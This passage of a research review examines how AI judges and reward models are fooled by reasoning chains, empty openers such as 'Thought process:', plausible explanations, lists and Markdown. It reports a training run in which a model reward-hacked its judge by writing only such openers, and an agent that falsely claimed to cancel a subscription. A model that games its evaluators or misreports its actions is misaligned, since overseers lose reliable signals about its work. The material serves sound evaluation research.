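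Individual judges did worse still. Qwen2.5-7B, a small standard model, chose the right answer in only 5% to 14% of cases, so it almost always accepted the fake argument. GPT-5 scored 58% to 64%, down from 83% to 94% on the same questions with the short phrases. GPT-5's result is the best evidence in THEATER that a capable judge will accept bad reasoning on a factual question.

However, the cue that looked least like reasoning often did the most harm. On Truthy-DPO, an appeal to expert opinion or common knowledge reduced accuracy to 49% for standard models and 44% for reasoning models. With fake reflection, accuracy was 56% and 53%, and with several sentences of analysis it was 60% for both groups. If judges rewarded visible steps and second thoughts, the longer texts should have misled them more than the appeal did. On the chemistry questions, the three cues did about equal harm.

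A judge that believes an unsupported claim about what experts think is too trusting, but that is different from being impressed by careful-looking reasoning. The claim also appeared outside both answers, so a judge might take it for a comment from the person asking the question, and going along with that person is another known weakness of language models.

The deep-reasoning and fake-reflection cues are more relevant to the question, but they contain false claims as well as the appearance of reasoning. In one example, the fake argument uses an invalid formula to calculate the energy needed to form phenol. A judge that accepts this argument has failed to check the chemistry, but the test can't show whether the same error would have misled it less without the appearance of reasoning.

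### Warning the judge

Wang and colleagues tried two remedies that need no further training. In one, they instructed the judge to check each inference and ignore elaborate but empty reasoning. In the other, they asked the judge to reflect on its own reasoning, for instance on whether superficial features were influencing it.

When the prompt contained the short phrases, the warning raised reasoning models' accuracy on the chemistry questions by 4 to 9 points, and self-reflection raised it by 4 to 10. Their accuracy reached 84% to 87%, compared with 76% with no cue, so the remedies did more than cancel the effect of the phrases. The remedies may have led the judges to work through the chemistry more carefully, which would help even without fake reasoning in the prompt.

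The remedies did little good on Truthy-DPO. The warning lowered the standard models' accuracy from 56% to 44% when the prompt contained fake reflection. Self-reflection lowered the reasoning models' average accuracy by 8 points after "on the second thought", but only because o1-mini fell from 99% to 20%. The average of the other nine did not change.

The dataset may explain part of the difficulty. Without an added cue, judges were right on Truthy-DPO only about 64% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. When a judge can barely distinguish the better answer, a small cue can change its verdict, and an instruction to be careful doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

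### A training run that ended in "Thought process:"

In the second study, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found by accident that a judge could be fooled. They were training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged each response against a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. During training, the responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

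Zhao and colleagues then gave the finished model 5,000 new questions. Its entire response was "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases and "Let's solve this problem step by step." in another 3%. The remaining responses were similar openings with nothing after them. Overall, the judge accepted about 90% of the responses as correct.

The reward explains why this happened. Suppose a model can solve half of its problems, so honest solutions get an average reward of 0.5 from an accurate judge. If the model instead writes an opening that the judge accepts 90% of the time, it averages 0.9 without solving anything. Training therefore makes the opening more common until the model writes almost nothing else. This is reward hacking, and it happened even though the judge was given the correct answer.

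The judge's instructions did not cause the error either, if it had the same prompt that Zhao and colleagues used in their later tests. Under that prompt, the judge must compare only the final answers and reject any solution that is unclear or incomplete, so it should have rejected "Thought process:", which contains no final answer.

### How often judges accept an empty reply

Zhao and colleagues submitted ten empty replies to a range of judges to find out how common the failure was. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the equivalents of "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from two general-subject data sets and three mathematics data sets, which ranged from primary-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME). Every reply is wrong, so the share a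 judge accepts is its false-positive rate.

The first four columns of figures below come from a data set of 6,000 questions on many subjects. The last column averages all ten replies over all five data sets.

| Judge | Blank | Comma | "Thought process:" | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 76.8% | 79.7% | 73.0% | 59.8% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 34.8% | 67.0% | 70.5% | 66.8% |
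| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8% | 7.5% | 11.7% | 15.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 0.3% | 28.9% | 23.8% | 14.6% |
| o1 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 12.4% |

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed these failures, because a judge can do well on the complete answers they contain and still accept most empty ones. On VerifyBench, which tests judges that have a reference answer, Llama 3 70B was right 92.5% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 94.3%.

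Whether the failure involves reasoning depends on the judge. Llama 3 70B accepted a comma more often than "Thought process:", so the reasoning phrase gave no advantage, and the judge was bad at rejecting empty replies in general.

GPT-4o did respond to the phrases. It accepted "Thought process:" three times as often as a blank on these questions, though it accepted the blank more often on the other four data sets, sometimes only slightly. The evidence is stronger for the sentence "Let's solve this problem step by step." GPT-4o accepted it more often than a blank on all five data sets, by 11 to 18 percentage points. On the arithmetic questions, it accepted the sentence 53.6% of the time, a blank 35.9% and a comma 0.3%.

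The largest effect of this kind came from Qwen2.5-72B on the competition problems, where it accepted 18% of blank replies and 82% of replies that said "Thought process:". But on the arithmetic questions, it accepted about 90% of both.

The results for o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet also varied with the subject. Both rejected nearly everything in the general data set. On the arithmetic questions, o1 accepted 34% of replies that said "Thought process:", twice the 17% of blank replies it accepted. Claude 4 Sonnet did the opposite on a set of school mathematics problems, accepting 58% of blank replies but only 24% of "Thought process:" replies.

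Zhao and colleagues also searched about 1.5 million sentences and phrases for ones close in meaning to the originals. With GPT-4o as judge on the general questions, "Let's do this step by step." succeeded 24% of the time and "Solution:" 23%, but "Thought experiment" succeeded only 5% of the time and "The solution" 2%. The two weaker phrases share words with the successful ones but don't read as the start of a worked solution, which supports the idea that GPT-4o was responding to something that looked like one.

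The prominence of "Thought process:" in the failed training run is weaker evidence. On most of the data sets, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a lone colon about as often as that phrase. Training can only reinforce what a model already writes from time to time, and language models often start a solution with an opening phrase but almost never reply with only a colon. The run would therefore probably have settled on an opening phrase even if the judge accepted one no more often than a lone colon.

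### Why larger judges did worse

Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family were not consistently harder to fool, although the human experiments suggested that people who know the subject are harder to fool than those who don't. Zhao and colleagues tested seven versions, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The smallest accepted the fewest empty replies, but its verdicts barely agreed with human ones. Errors rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The 7 and 14 billion versions made few errors and agreed well with people.

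The proposed explanation is that a large judge solves the problem itself, then compares its own answer, instead of the submitted one, with the reference answer. If they match, it outputs "yes" almost regardless of the submitted reply. Zhao and colleagues occasionally saw Claude 4 do this.

They tested the idea by removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on the arithmetic questions and from 54% to zero on the competition problems. On one of the general data sets it fell only from 62% to 50%, so something else must be causing false positives there.

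Where this explanation holds, the judge was grading its own work and crediting it to the model being judged, not rewarding the look of reasoning. That is still a serious fault, and a model in training can exploit it, but making the judge less sensitive to style would not fix it.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%.

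### Training a judge to reject openings

Zhao and colleagues repaired the fault by training new judges. They took 20,000 questions from an existing collection of 160,000 graded answers and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually introduces the task without starting to solve it. In a question about students' donations, for example, the sentence only lists the three statistics to be found. They labeled all 20,000 sentences as wrong and trained two Qwen2.5 models on them together with the original 160,000 graded answers.

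The 7-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of the empty replies on average and 2.9% in its worst case. None of the ten test replies were in its training data, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. It also remained good at ordinary grading. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

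The 20,000 sentences account for only part of the improvement. An earlier judge, built from the same base model and trained on the 160,000 graded answers alone, accepted 1.1% of the empty replies on average, compared with 12.6% for the base model. Training on graded answers therefore removed most of the errors, and adding the first sentences removed most of the rest. The added sentences helped most clearly in the worst case, where the acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

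A judge can therefore learn from graded examples to ignore an opening phrase. But an empty reply is an easy case because it plainly contains no answer. Zhao and colleagues leave phrases from later in a reasoning chain, such as signs of reflection or self-checking, to future work. A complete solution with a well-written mistake in the middle would be a harder test for both the original and repaired judges.

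### Explanations that fit the answer

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that harder case. In it, 14 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded answers to questions about images such as charts and medical scans, without a reference answer. Each judge graded the same answer with and without a supporting explanation. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and explanations, and 96 of the 180 answers in the main test were wrong.

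The judges accepted an average of 58% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 70% with a plain justification, and 71% with a reasoning chain. They also accepted more of the correct answers, up from 77% to 87% and 88% respectively. On average, they became more willing to accept answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, which greatly understates the damage, as in the invented example of the judge that accepts more of everything.

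This experiment has the control that THEATER lacks. Cai and colleagues also attached generic text that had the form of an explanation but did not mention the question, and it made the judges slightly less likely to accept an answer. When they attached a reasoning chain from a different question in the same field, the judges rejected correct answers 31 points more often. The text had to support the particular answer, not just look like an explanation, to make the judges more likely to accept that answer.

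Random variation can't explain the result either. Of the wrong answers a judge had called "definitely incorrect", it accepted 36% to 39% when they came with a plausible explanation, but only 10% when they came with the generic text.

Cai and colleagues had the explanations rewritten with 41 persuasion techniques, and on average the rewritten versions misled the judges no more than a plain justification did. The most rhetorical techniques were no more effective than the least rhetorical ones. These results count against the simplest form of the critics' case, that judges reward style for its own sake, but support the criticism that judges accept a specific and coherent argument without checking it against the evidence they are given.

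Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations. On a set of easy questions that the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, they rejected 84% of wrong answers given without an explanation and 77% of those given with a persuasive one. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of these questions correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by 7 percentage points when wrong answers came with a persuasive explanation.

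Two of the 14 judges did not follow the pattern in the main test. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 62% of wrong answers that had no explanation and 68% of those with a plain one. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 28% and 39%. But plausible explanations did mislead GPT-5.6 Luna on a second set of questions, about objects in photographs.

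## The case that reasoning is evidence and capable judges use it

In most of the experiments that count against AI judges, researchers supplied reasoning meant to mislead, whereas models normally write reasoning to work out the answer. Defenders of AI judges argue that reasoning written for that purpose is evidence of whether the answer is right, much as a teacher learns more from a pupil's working than from the final answer alone. They say judges should take the reasoning into account, and that mistakes come from judges too weak to check it.

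To test this, Tu and colleagues had ten judges grade the same answers with and without the reasoning chain. They expected strong judges to behave like experts, who use an explanation to look for errors, and weak judges to behave like novices, who may believe a fluent but wrong one.

### What a chain can tell a judge

One of their questions was when Toyota first came to the United States. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, answered 1958, but the correct answer is 1957. A judge that doesn't know the date can't spot the mistake from the answer alone. But the model's reasoning chain mentions that some sources might give 1957 for the first imports before it settles on 1958. A judge that reads the chain can see that the model was unsure and that 1957 was the alternative.

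Another question was who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is. The model named the wrong woman, and its chain starts by placing the song on the wrong album. That error gives a judge that knows the band's albums a reason to distrust the rest, but a judge that doesn't know them reads a consistent story about a fan who appeared in the video. Tu and colleagues suggest that chains mislead weak judges this way, by staying coherent after an early error.

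Some preliminary evidence also suggests that reasoning chains carry information in general. Xu (2026) split the reasoning behind model-written biographies into single facts and labeled each by how certain the model sounded. Facts stated with high certainty were more likely to be correct.

A judge that made perfect use of a chain of reasoning would be at least as accurate on average with it as without it, because it could always ignore the chain and give the verdict it would have given anyway. If a judge's accuracy falls when it sees the chain, it is using the chain badly.

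Still, flawed reasoning does not prove that the answer is wrong. Tu and colleagues point out that developers usually train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right, without directly supervising the steps, so a model can reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. A judge asked only about the answer would be mistaken to reject it because of those flaws. How much a flawed step should count against an answer depends on how often flawed steps lead to right answers.

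### Ten judges on factual questions

Three sizes of Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning chains. Tu and colleagues classed three of the ten judges (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) as strong, based on their size and how well they answered questions themselves. They classed the other seven, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and GLM-4 families, as weak. All ten judges date from 2024 and 2025. The team sampled 500 questions from each of four data sets, two factual (Natural Questions and HotpotQA) and two mathematical (GSM8K and MATH500).

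The judge had to reply with only "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. A "rejection" therefore includes cases where the judge merely had doubts.

The clearest results come from Natural Questions, where Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and only 23.2% of them were correct. As a judge, Qwen3-8B passed 57.8% of the answers without seeing the reasoning chains and 88.0% when it saw them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 43.0% to 18.8%. All seven weak judges passed more answers when they saw the chains, and all three strong judges passed fewer.

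Tu and colleagues report wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers. Qwen3-8B's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, can be calculated from these figures and rises from 50% without the reasoning chain to 86% with it. The same method gives the share of right answers each judge accepted.

We can measure how informative a pass is by its likelihood ratio, which is the acceptance rate on right answers divided by the acceptance rate on wrong ones. As with fluency, a ratio of 1 means that a pass gives no information about whether the answer is right.

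| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with chain | Right answers accepted, without → with chain | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.7 → 1.1 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% | 3.9 → 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 2.9 → 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 2.0 → 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 3.2 → 7.4 |

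Of all the answers judged, 23.2% were right. Among those Claude accepted, 49% were right when it judged without the reasoning chain and 69% when it judged with it. For Qwen3-8B, the figure fell from 34% without the chain to 25% with it, barely above what accepting answers at random would give.

Tu and colleagues also counted how often individual verdicts changed. Of all answers, 34.0% were wrong answers that Qwen3-8B first rejected and then accepted. For Claude, 0.6% were, while 16.6% were wrong answers that it first accepted and then rejected. When the chain changed Claude's verdict on a wrong answer, the new verdict was almost always correct. This is the best evidence for the view that capable judges use reasoning to find errors.

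GLM-4-Z1-32B fits that view less well. When it judged answers alone, it was right 79.4% of the time, more often than any of the strong judges, but its false-positive rate tripled when it was also shown the reasoning chains.

Attributing the chain to another model seems to matter little. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B passed 61.4% of its own answers when it judged each one immediately after writing it. When it judged its answers as if they came from another model, it passed 61.7% with the chain and 53.7% without it.

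### What Claude's caution cost

Claude also rejected many more right answers after it saw the chains. Of the 500 answers, 116 were right and 384 were wrong. With the chains, Claude accepted 29 wrong answers instead of 110, but it rejected 51 right ones (44% of all the right answers) instead of 11 (9%). A pass from Claude became better evidence that an answer was right, but a rejection became weaker evidence that it was wrong, since the share of rejected answers that were right rose from 4% to 13%.

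Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%. Claude's balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, fell from 81% to 74%.

Part of its apparent improvement may therefore come from a stricter standard. A judge that only applied a higher threshold for saying "certain" would accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, and the likelihood ratio of a pass would usually rise even if the judge had found no errors in the chains. DeepSeek-V3.1 gives clearer support, though the gain is small. Its balanced accuracy rose from 73% to 76%, so it gained more accuracy on wrong answers than it lost on right ones.

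Whether Claude's trade is good depends on the purpose. Someone choosing examples to train a model on might gladly lose 40 more right answers to keep out 81 wrong ones. The trade is bad for a leaderboard, because the gap between Claude's acceptance rates on right and wrong answers fell from 62 to 48 points. A true lead of 10 points would therefore appear as 4.8 points instead of 6.2. The gap fell much further for Qwen3-8B, from 35 points to 10.

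### Mathematics and other writers

The strong judges' advantage is less clear on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Qwen3-8B got 26.6% of them right. When the judges saw the chains, GPT-4o's false-positive rate fell from 21% to 16%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 16% to 7%. But DeepSeek-V3.1 also rejected 68% of right answers, up from 38%, and neither judge became more accurate overall.

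On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, 94% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% without the reasoning chain to 94.6% with it, but the number of wrong answers it accepted also rose, from 12 of 30 to 26. The three strong judges also accepted slightly more wrong answers with the chain: GPT-4o went from 19 to 20, DeepSeek-V3.1 from 25 to 28, and Claude from 9 to 11. These differences are too small to mean much, but there is no sign here that the strong judges were finding errors in the reasoning.

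Claude's verdicts on these easy problems were also surprisingly unstable. After reading the chains, it switched from accepting a right answer to rejecting it in 14% of all cases. Since it rejected fewer right answers overall, it must also have switched from rejecting to accepting in about 18%. Tu and colleagues ran the judges with some randomness in their outputs, so some of these reversals may be unrelated to the chains.

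Tu and colleagues made a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers from MATH500, which is harder. The false-positive rate of the Qwen3-8B judge rose from 53% to 84%. None of the strong judges became more accurate: GPT-4o fell from 95.7% to 90.0%, DeepSeek-V3.1 from 58.6% to 56.4%, and Claude from 63.6% to 62.1%. Of the six judges, only the 8-billion-parameter Llama improved, and Tu and colleagues had classed it as weak.

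Claude's improvement on Natural Questions also depends on which model wrote the answers. With chains from Qwen3-14B its accuracy stayed at 77.2%, and with chains from Qwen3-32B it fell from 73.0% to 70.4%. Without chains, Claude passed 43.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers but only 14.0% and 11.8% of those from the two larger models, although the larger models were right more often. Tu and colleagues don't explain this difference. Because Claude was already rejecting most of the larger models' answers, including correct ones, it had few wrong ones left to catch.

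### Chains that misled every judge

The most serious evidence against the position in this experiment comes from reasoning chains written by DeepSeek-V3.1. When Tu and colleagues gave these to six judges, including all three strong ones, every judge's pass rate rose on both data sets. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 52.8% to 91.6% and Claude's from 48.8% to 69.8%, although only 46.4% of the answers were right.

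When Claude judged these answers on their own, it accepted 92% of the right ones and 12% of the wrong ones, for a likelihood ratio of 7.9. With the reasoning chains included, it accepted 78% of the right ones and 63% of the wrong ones, and the ratio fell to 1.2. Its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 55.8%. Greater leniency alone doesn't explain the drop, because Claude also accepted fewer right answers. GPT-4o's likelihood ratio fell from 5.5 to 1.1.

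Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Claude rejected 88% of the wrong answers when it saw only the answers, but accepted most of them once it also read the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1 writes plausible, well-structured chains of reasoning even when its answer is wrong. If so, its right and wrong answers come with similar chains, and a judge that gives weight to the chain is relying on weaker evidence than it already had.

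The judges had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, and they might have done better if they could have checked the chains step by step. But letting a weak judge reason for longer doesn't always help. *SLMJury* (2026) raised Qwen2.5-3B's limit from 10 tokens to 8,192 for judging students' solutions, and the model's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell from 96.0% to 85.5%. Most of the new errors were on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong answer, where the judge followed the student's steps to the same mistake.

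### What interrupting the chain does

Tu and colleagues tested which properties of a reasoning chain judges respond to. They added four irrelevant truths, such as that adults typically have 206 bones, to the beginning or end of Qwen3-8B's chains, then made some of these statements false. This test used a different sample of Natural Questions, on which 44.8% of the answers were right. The table gives pass rates.

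| Judge | No chain | Intact chain | True facts at start | True facts at end | One false fact at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8% | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

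This test measures coherence, although Tu and colleagues call it a test of fluency. The inserted sentences are easy to read and the rest of the chain keeps its wording, so the test can't show whether judges give credit for polished prose, headings or numbered steps.

It does show that coherence matters a great deal to most of these judges. Four true statements at the start cut the pass rates of Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o by 30 points each. Making one of them false lowered the rates by only another 2 and 5 points, respectively. Making a second one false lowered Qwen3-8B's pass rate to 51.4% and GPT-4o's to 8.6%, but further false statements had no consistent effect.

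Statements at the end usually lowered pass rates much less than the same statements at the start. GPT-4o's pass rate fell by 9 points instead of 30, and Qwen3-8B's fell by 5. Tu and colleagues compare this to human readers, who may distrust a whole argument that begins with an error but keep their confidence in earlier steps when the error comes last. Distrusting the whole argument would be sensible if the later steps depended on the inserted statements, but no step in an answer about Toyota depends on the number of bones in the body.

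DeepSeek-V3.1's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong judges weigh the evidence in a chain of reasoning. When Tu and colleagues put four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the chain and left the answer unchanged, the model accepted 1.0% of the answers. Even if all of those were right, it must have rejected about 98% of the right answers. The added statements had no bearing on whether an answer was right. They might be a sign that the writer had malfunctioned, but that would justify some extra doubt, not rejecting nearly every answer.

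### What makes a judge capable

Defenders can reply that "strong" was a crude label, and that what matters is whether the judge can solve the problem itself. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this. In the study, 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, wrote solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning, then judged one another's solutions. The judges explained their reasoning before each verdict and had no reference answers.

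Models that solved more problems were generally better judges. Solving ability and balanced accuracy were most strongly correlated on problems of medium difficulty, at above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, even for the best judges. The judges often worked out their own solution and compared it with the one they were grading. In a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts on hard problems, 39% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution.

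The ability of the model that wrote the solution mattered too. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Two reasoning models showed the same pattern when they served as judges. Zhou and colleagues compared solutions to problems that every writer sometimes got wrong, so the gap isn't simply due to stronger writers failing on harder problems. Solutions from weaker writers contained contradictions or arithmetic slips, or lacked a final answer, while those from stronger writers tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and reason consistently from it.

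A judge can therefore be strong enough to catch one writer's errors and too weak to catch another's, which may help explain why Claude did well with Qwen3-8B's chains and badly with DeepSeek-V3.1's. Being able to solve the problem isn't always enough either. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their performance as judges on those problems differed by about 10 points.

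The newest models are particularly hard to evaluate because there may be no stronger model to judge them. Some methods correct a judge's bias by combining many of its verdicts with a small number of trusted labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

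### Whether judges check the steps they read

A capable judge might also know enough to check a chain of reasoning but not do so. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this by changing one number in the middle of the reasoning in each of 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems, leaving the final answer right. The judges reasoned before giving their verdicts, and their instructions strongly emphasized the solutions' reasoning. DeepSeek V4-Flash accepted 93% of the solutions both before and after the change, and Qwen3.6-35B accepted 98% both times.

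These judges did detect wrong final answers. When the researchers changed only the last number, acceptance fell to 18% for V4-Flash and 34% for Qwen3.6. But when they used the same wrong number throughout the chain, so that the reasoning seemed to support it, acceptance rose to 25% and 54%, even though this version contained more errors. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges mainly checked whether the chain agreed with the answer.

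In a sense the judges were using the chain as evidence, since an answer that conflicts with its own working deserves suspicion. But they weren't doing what the position requires, which is to check whether the steps hold up. However, the researchers didn't verify that every altered number affected later steps, so a judge could reasonably have treated some of the changes as slips. They also didn't test the leading companies' strongest models.

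A judge can also read every step of an AI agent's work without checking the agent's reply against those steps. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter judge saw all six steps of an automated customer-service task and the agent's reply, which claimed that it had cancelled the customer's subscription. No step mentioned a subscription. The judge went through the steps one by one, found that they followed the procedure, and reported no fault with a confidence of 0.92. Across 50 replies that each contained an invented sentence, it missed the problem in 41, and in 11 of those it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

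### The condition the position needs

A chain of reasoning is evidence about an answer only if right and wrong answers tend to come with different chains. Qwen3-8B's chains partly met this condition because the model wrote down its doubts and mistaken premises. Tu and colleagues used existing models without training them to persuade the judges. Even so, DeepSeek-V3.1's chains reduced the likelihood ratio of a pass from Claude to 1.2, meaning that Claude was 1.2 times as likely to pass a right answer as a wrong one.

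A writer rewarded when a judge accepts its answers has an incentive to leave out anything that reveals its errors. In the Toyota example, it would gain by omitting the remark that some sources give 1957, since that remark can only make a judge doubt the answer. If training removes such signs from wrong answers, the reasoning chains for right and wrong answers become more alike, and the likelihood ratio moves toward 1 however well the judge reads them.

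Steps that the judge can check for itself are an exception, because a judge that works out 7 × 13 can reject an answer of 93 however the writer was trained. But a writer trained against a judge can learn to make its mistakes in the steps that the judge doesn't check. The case for showing judges the reasoning therefore holds only if the writer wasn't trained against the judge, or if the judge checks every step on which the answer depends.

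## Which surface features raise an AI judge's score

The research on humans suggested that AI judges might give credit for visible steps and lists, length, signs of effort, technical vocabulary and coherence, but less credit if they know the subject.

Critics of AI judges often use the word "style" for three different kinds of change. Suppose a model solves an equation by dividing both sides by x. Numbering the steps is styling because it adds nothing to the solution. Adding "this assumes that x is not zero" makes the solution more explicit, which may help a student but seem obvious to a mathematician. Adding "I substituted the result back and it works" is a false claim if the model never did so. A judge that accepts the false claim has failed to check it, but one that rewards the stated assumption may only be applying a preference that some readers share.

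### Lists and headings

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the effect of layout on five AI judges between April and June 2025. Each judge compared two versions of an answer, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, which produces headings, bullet points and bold type. The content was the same, so the right verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the Markdown version minus the share for the prose version. A judge that chose Markdown 88% of the time and prose 12% would score 0.76.

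Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Soumik showed every pair in both orders, so a preference for one position can't explain these scores.

When both answers were identical, no judge favored either position by more than 0.04. But in a separate test on ordinary answers, Soumik asked each judge twice, with the order reversed, and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 4% to 21%, so about one verdict in six seems to have depended on the order.

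The preference for Markdown was strongest on technical subjects. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Markdown version in all 20 comparisons. On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, in which case part of the preference is reasonable.

To see whether people share the judges' preference for Markdown, Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked Markdown 57% of the time and agreed on only 53% of the pairs. On the same pairs, GPT-4o picked Markdown 53% of the time and the other four judges picked it between 73% and 97% of the time. There were only two human raters, and one of them had designed the experiment.

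A larger comparison suggests that people like lists more than those two raters did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) exaggerated one feature of an answer at a time, using the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues had proposed. For each feature, three people rated each of 100 pairs, as did four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of cases, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs.

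The reward models had probably learned this preference from people. In a sample of their training data, human raters chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one of two answers was structured as a list. A model can make such a moderate preference nearly unanimous. If 65% of raters prefer lists and two answers don't otherwise differ, a model that always predicts the more likely choice will pick the list every time.

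Soumik and Bharadwaj's team each started with features they already suspected of swaying judges. For *Auditing the Judge*, researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University instead searched for features that could explain why judges and people disagreed. They then took cases where the judge and people had agreed, edited the answers, and counted how often the judge changed its verdict.

*GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on a study that drew on 1,830 disagreements from five public data sets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list had the largest effect, reversing 28.6% of verdicts on average and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. A focus on implementation reversed an average of 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%.

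Any rewrite may change a few verdicts by chance, but the narrative rewrites changed only 7.9%, so chance probably explains little of the effect of lists. A bigger problem is that a "comprehensive" list may contain more information than the original answer, so the people who had agreed with the judge might also have changed their minds after reading it. GPT-4o may respond more to how much a list covers than to bullet points, which might also explain why it reacted so strongly here and so weakly to Markdown in Soumik's test.

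### When form and substance conflict

A judge that prefers Markdown when two answers have the same content might still choose a plain right answer over a well-formatted wrong one. Soumik also gave the five judges 200 items from LLMBar, a test in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficially appealing features. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the strongest preference for Markdown, scored highest at 83.5%, while GPT-4o, which had the weakest, scored 73.4%. Five judges are too few to establish a pattern, but preferring Markdown evidently doesn't prevent a judge from recognizing the better answer.

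The results were worse for research proposals. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 ideas from conference papers and had a language model write 15 variants of each. Some variants changed only the presentation, such as by sounding more certain or stressing novelty. Others changed the substance by removing support for the idea, adding a logical weakness or adding real detail. In pairs that differed in substance, the judges scored the stronger idea higher only 50.4% of the time. When the stronger idea was presented plainly and the weaker one persuasively, the judges scored the stronger idea higher 55.4% of the time.

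Equal scores counted as failures, so 50.4% is not the same as guessing. Persuasive presentation didn't seem to make the judges less accurate, although the two sets of pairs were not identical. Their main weakness may have been failing to notice missing support or faulty logic, whether or not the presentation was persuasive.

Ji and colleagues tried a remedy, and the results fit this reading. They trained a small model to identify the style of a proposal and warn the judge about it. The judges' two success rates in recognizing the stronger ideas rose to 75.9% and 89.9%, but the researchers' measure of how much style moved the scores fell only from 0.566 to 0.501.

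### Length

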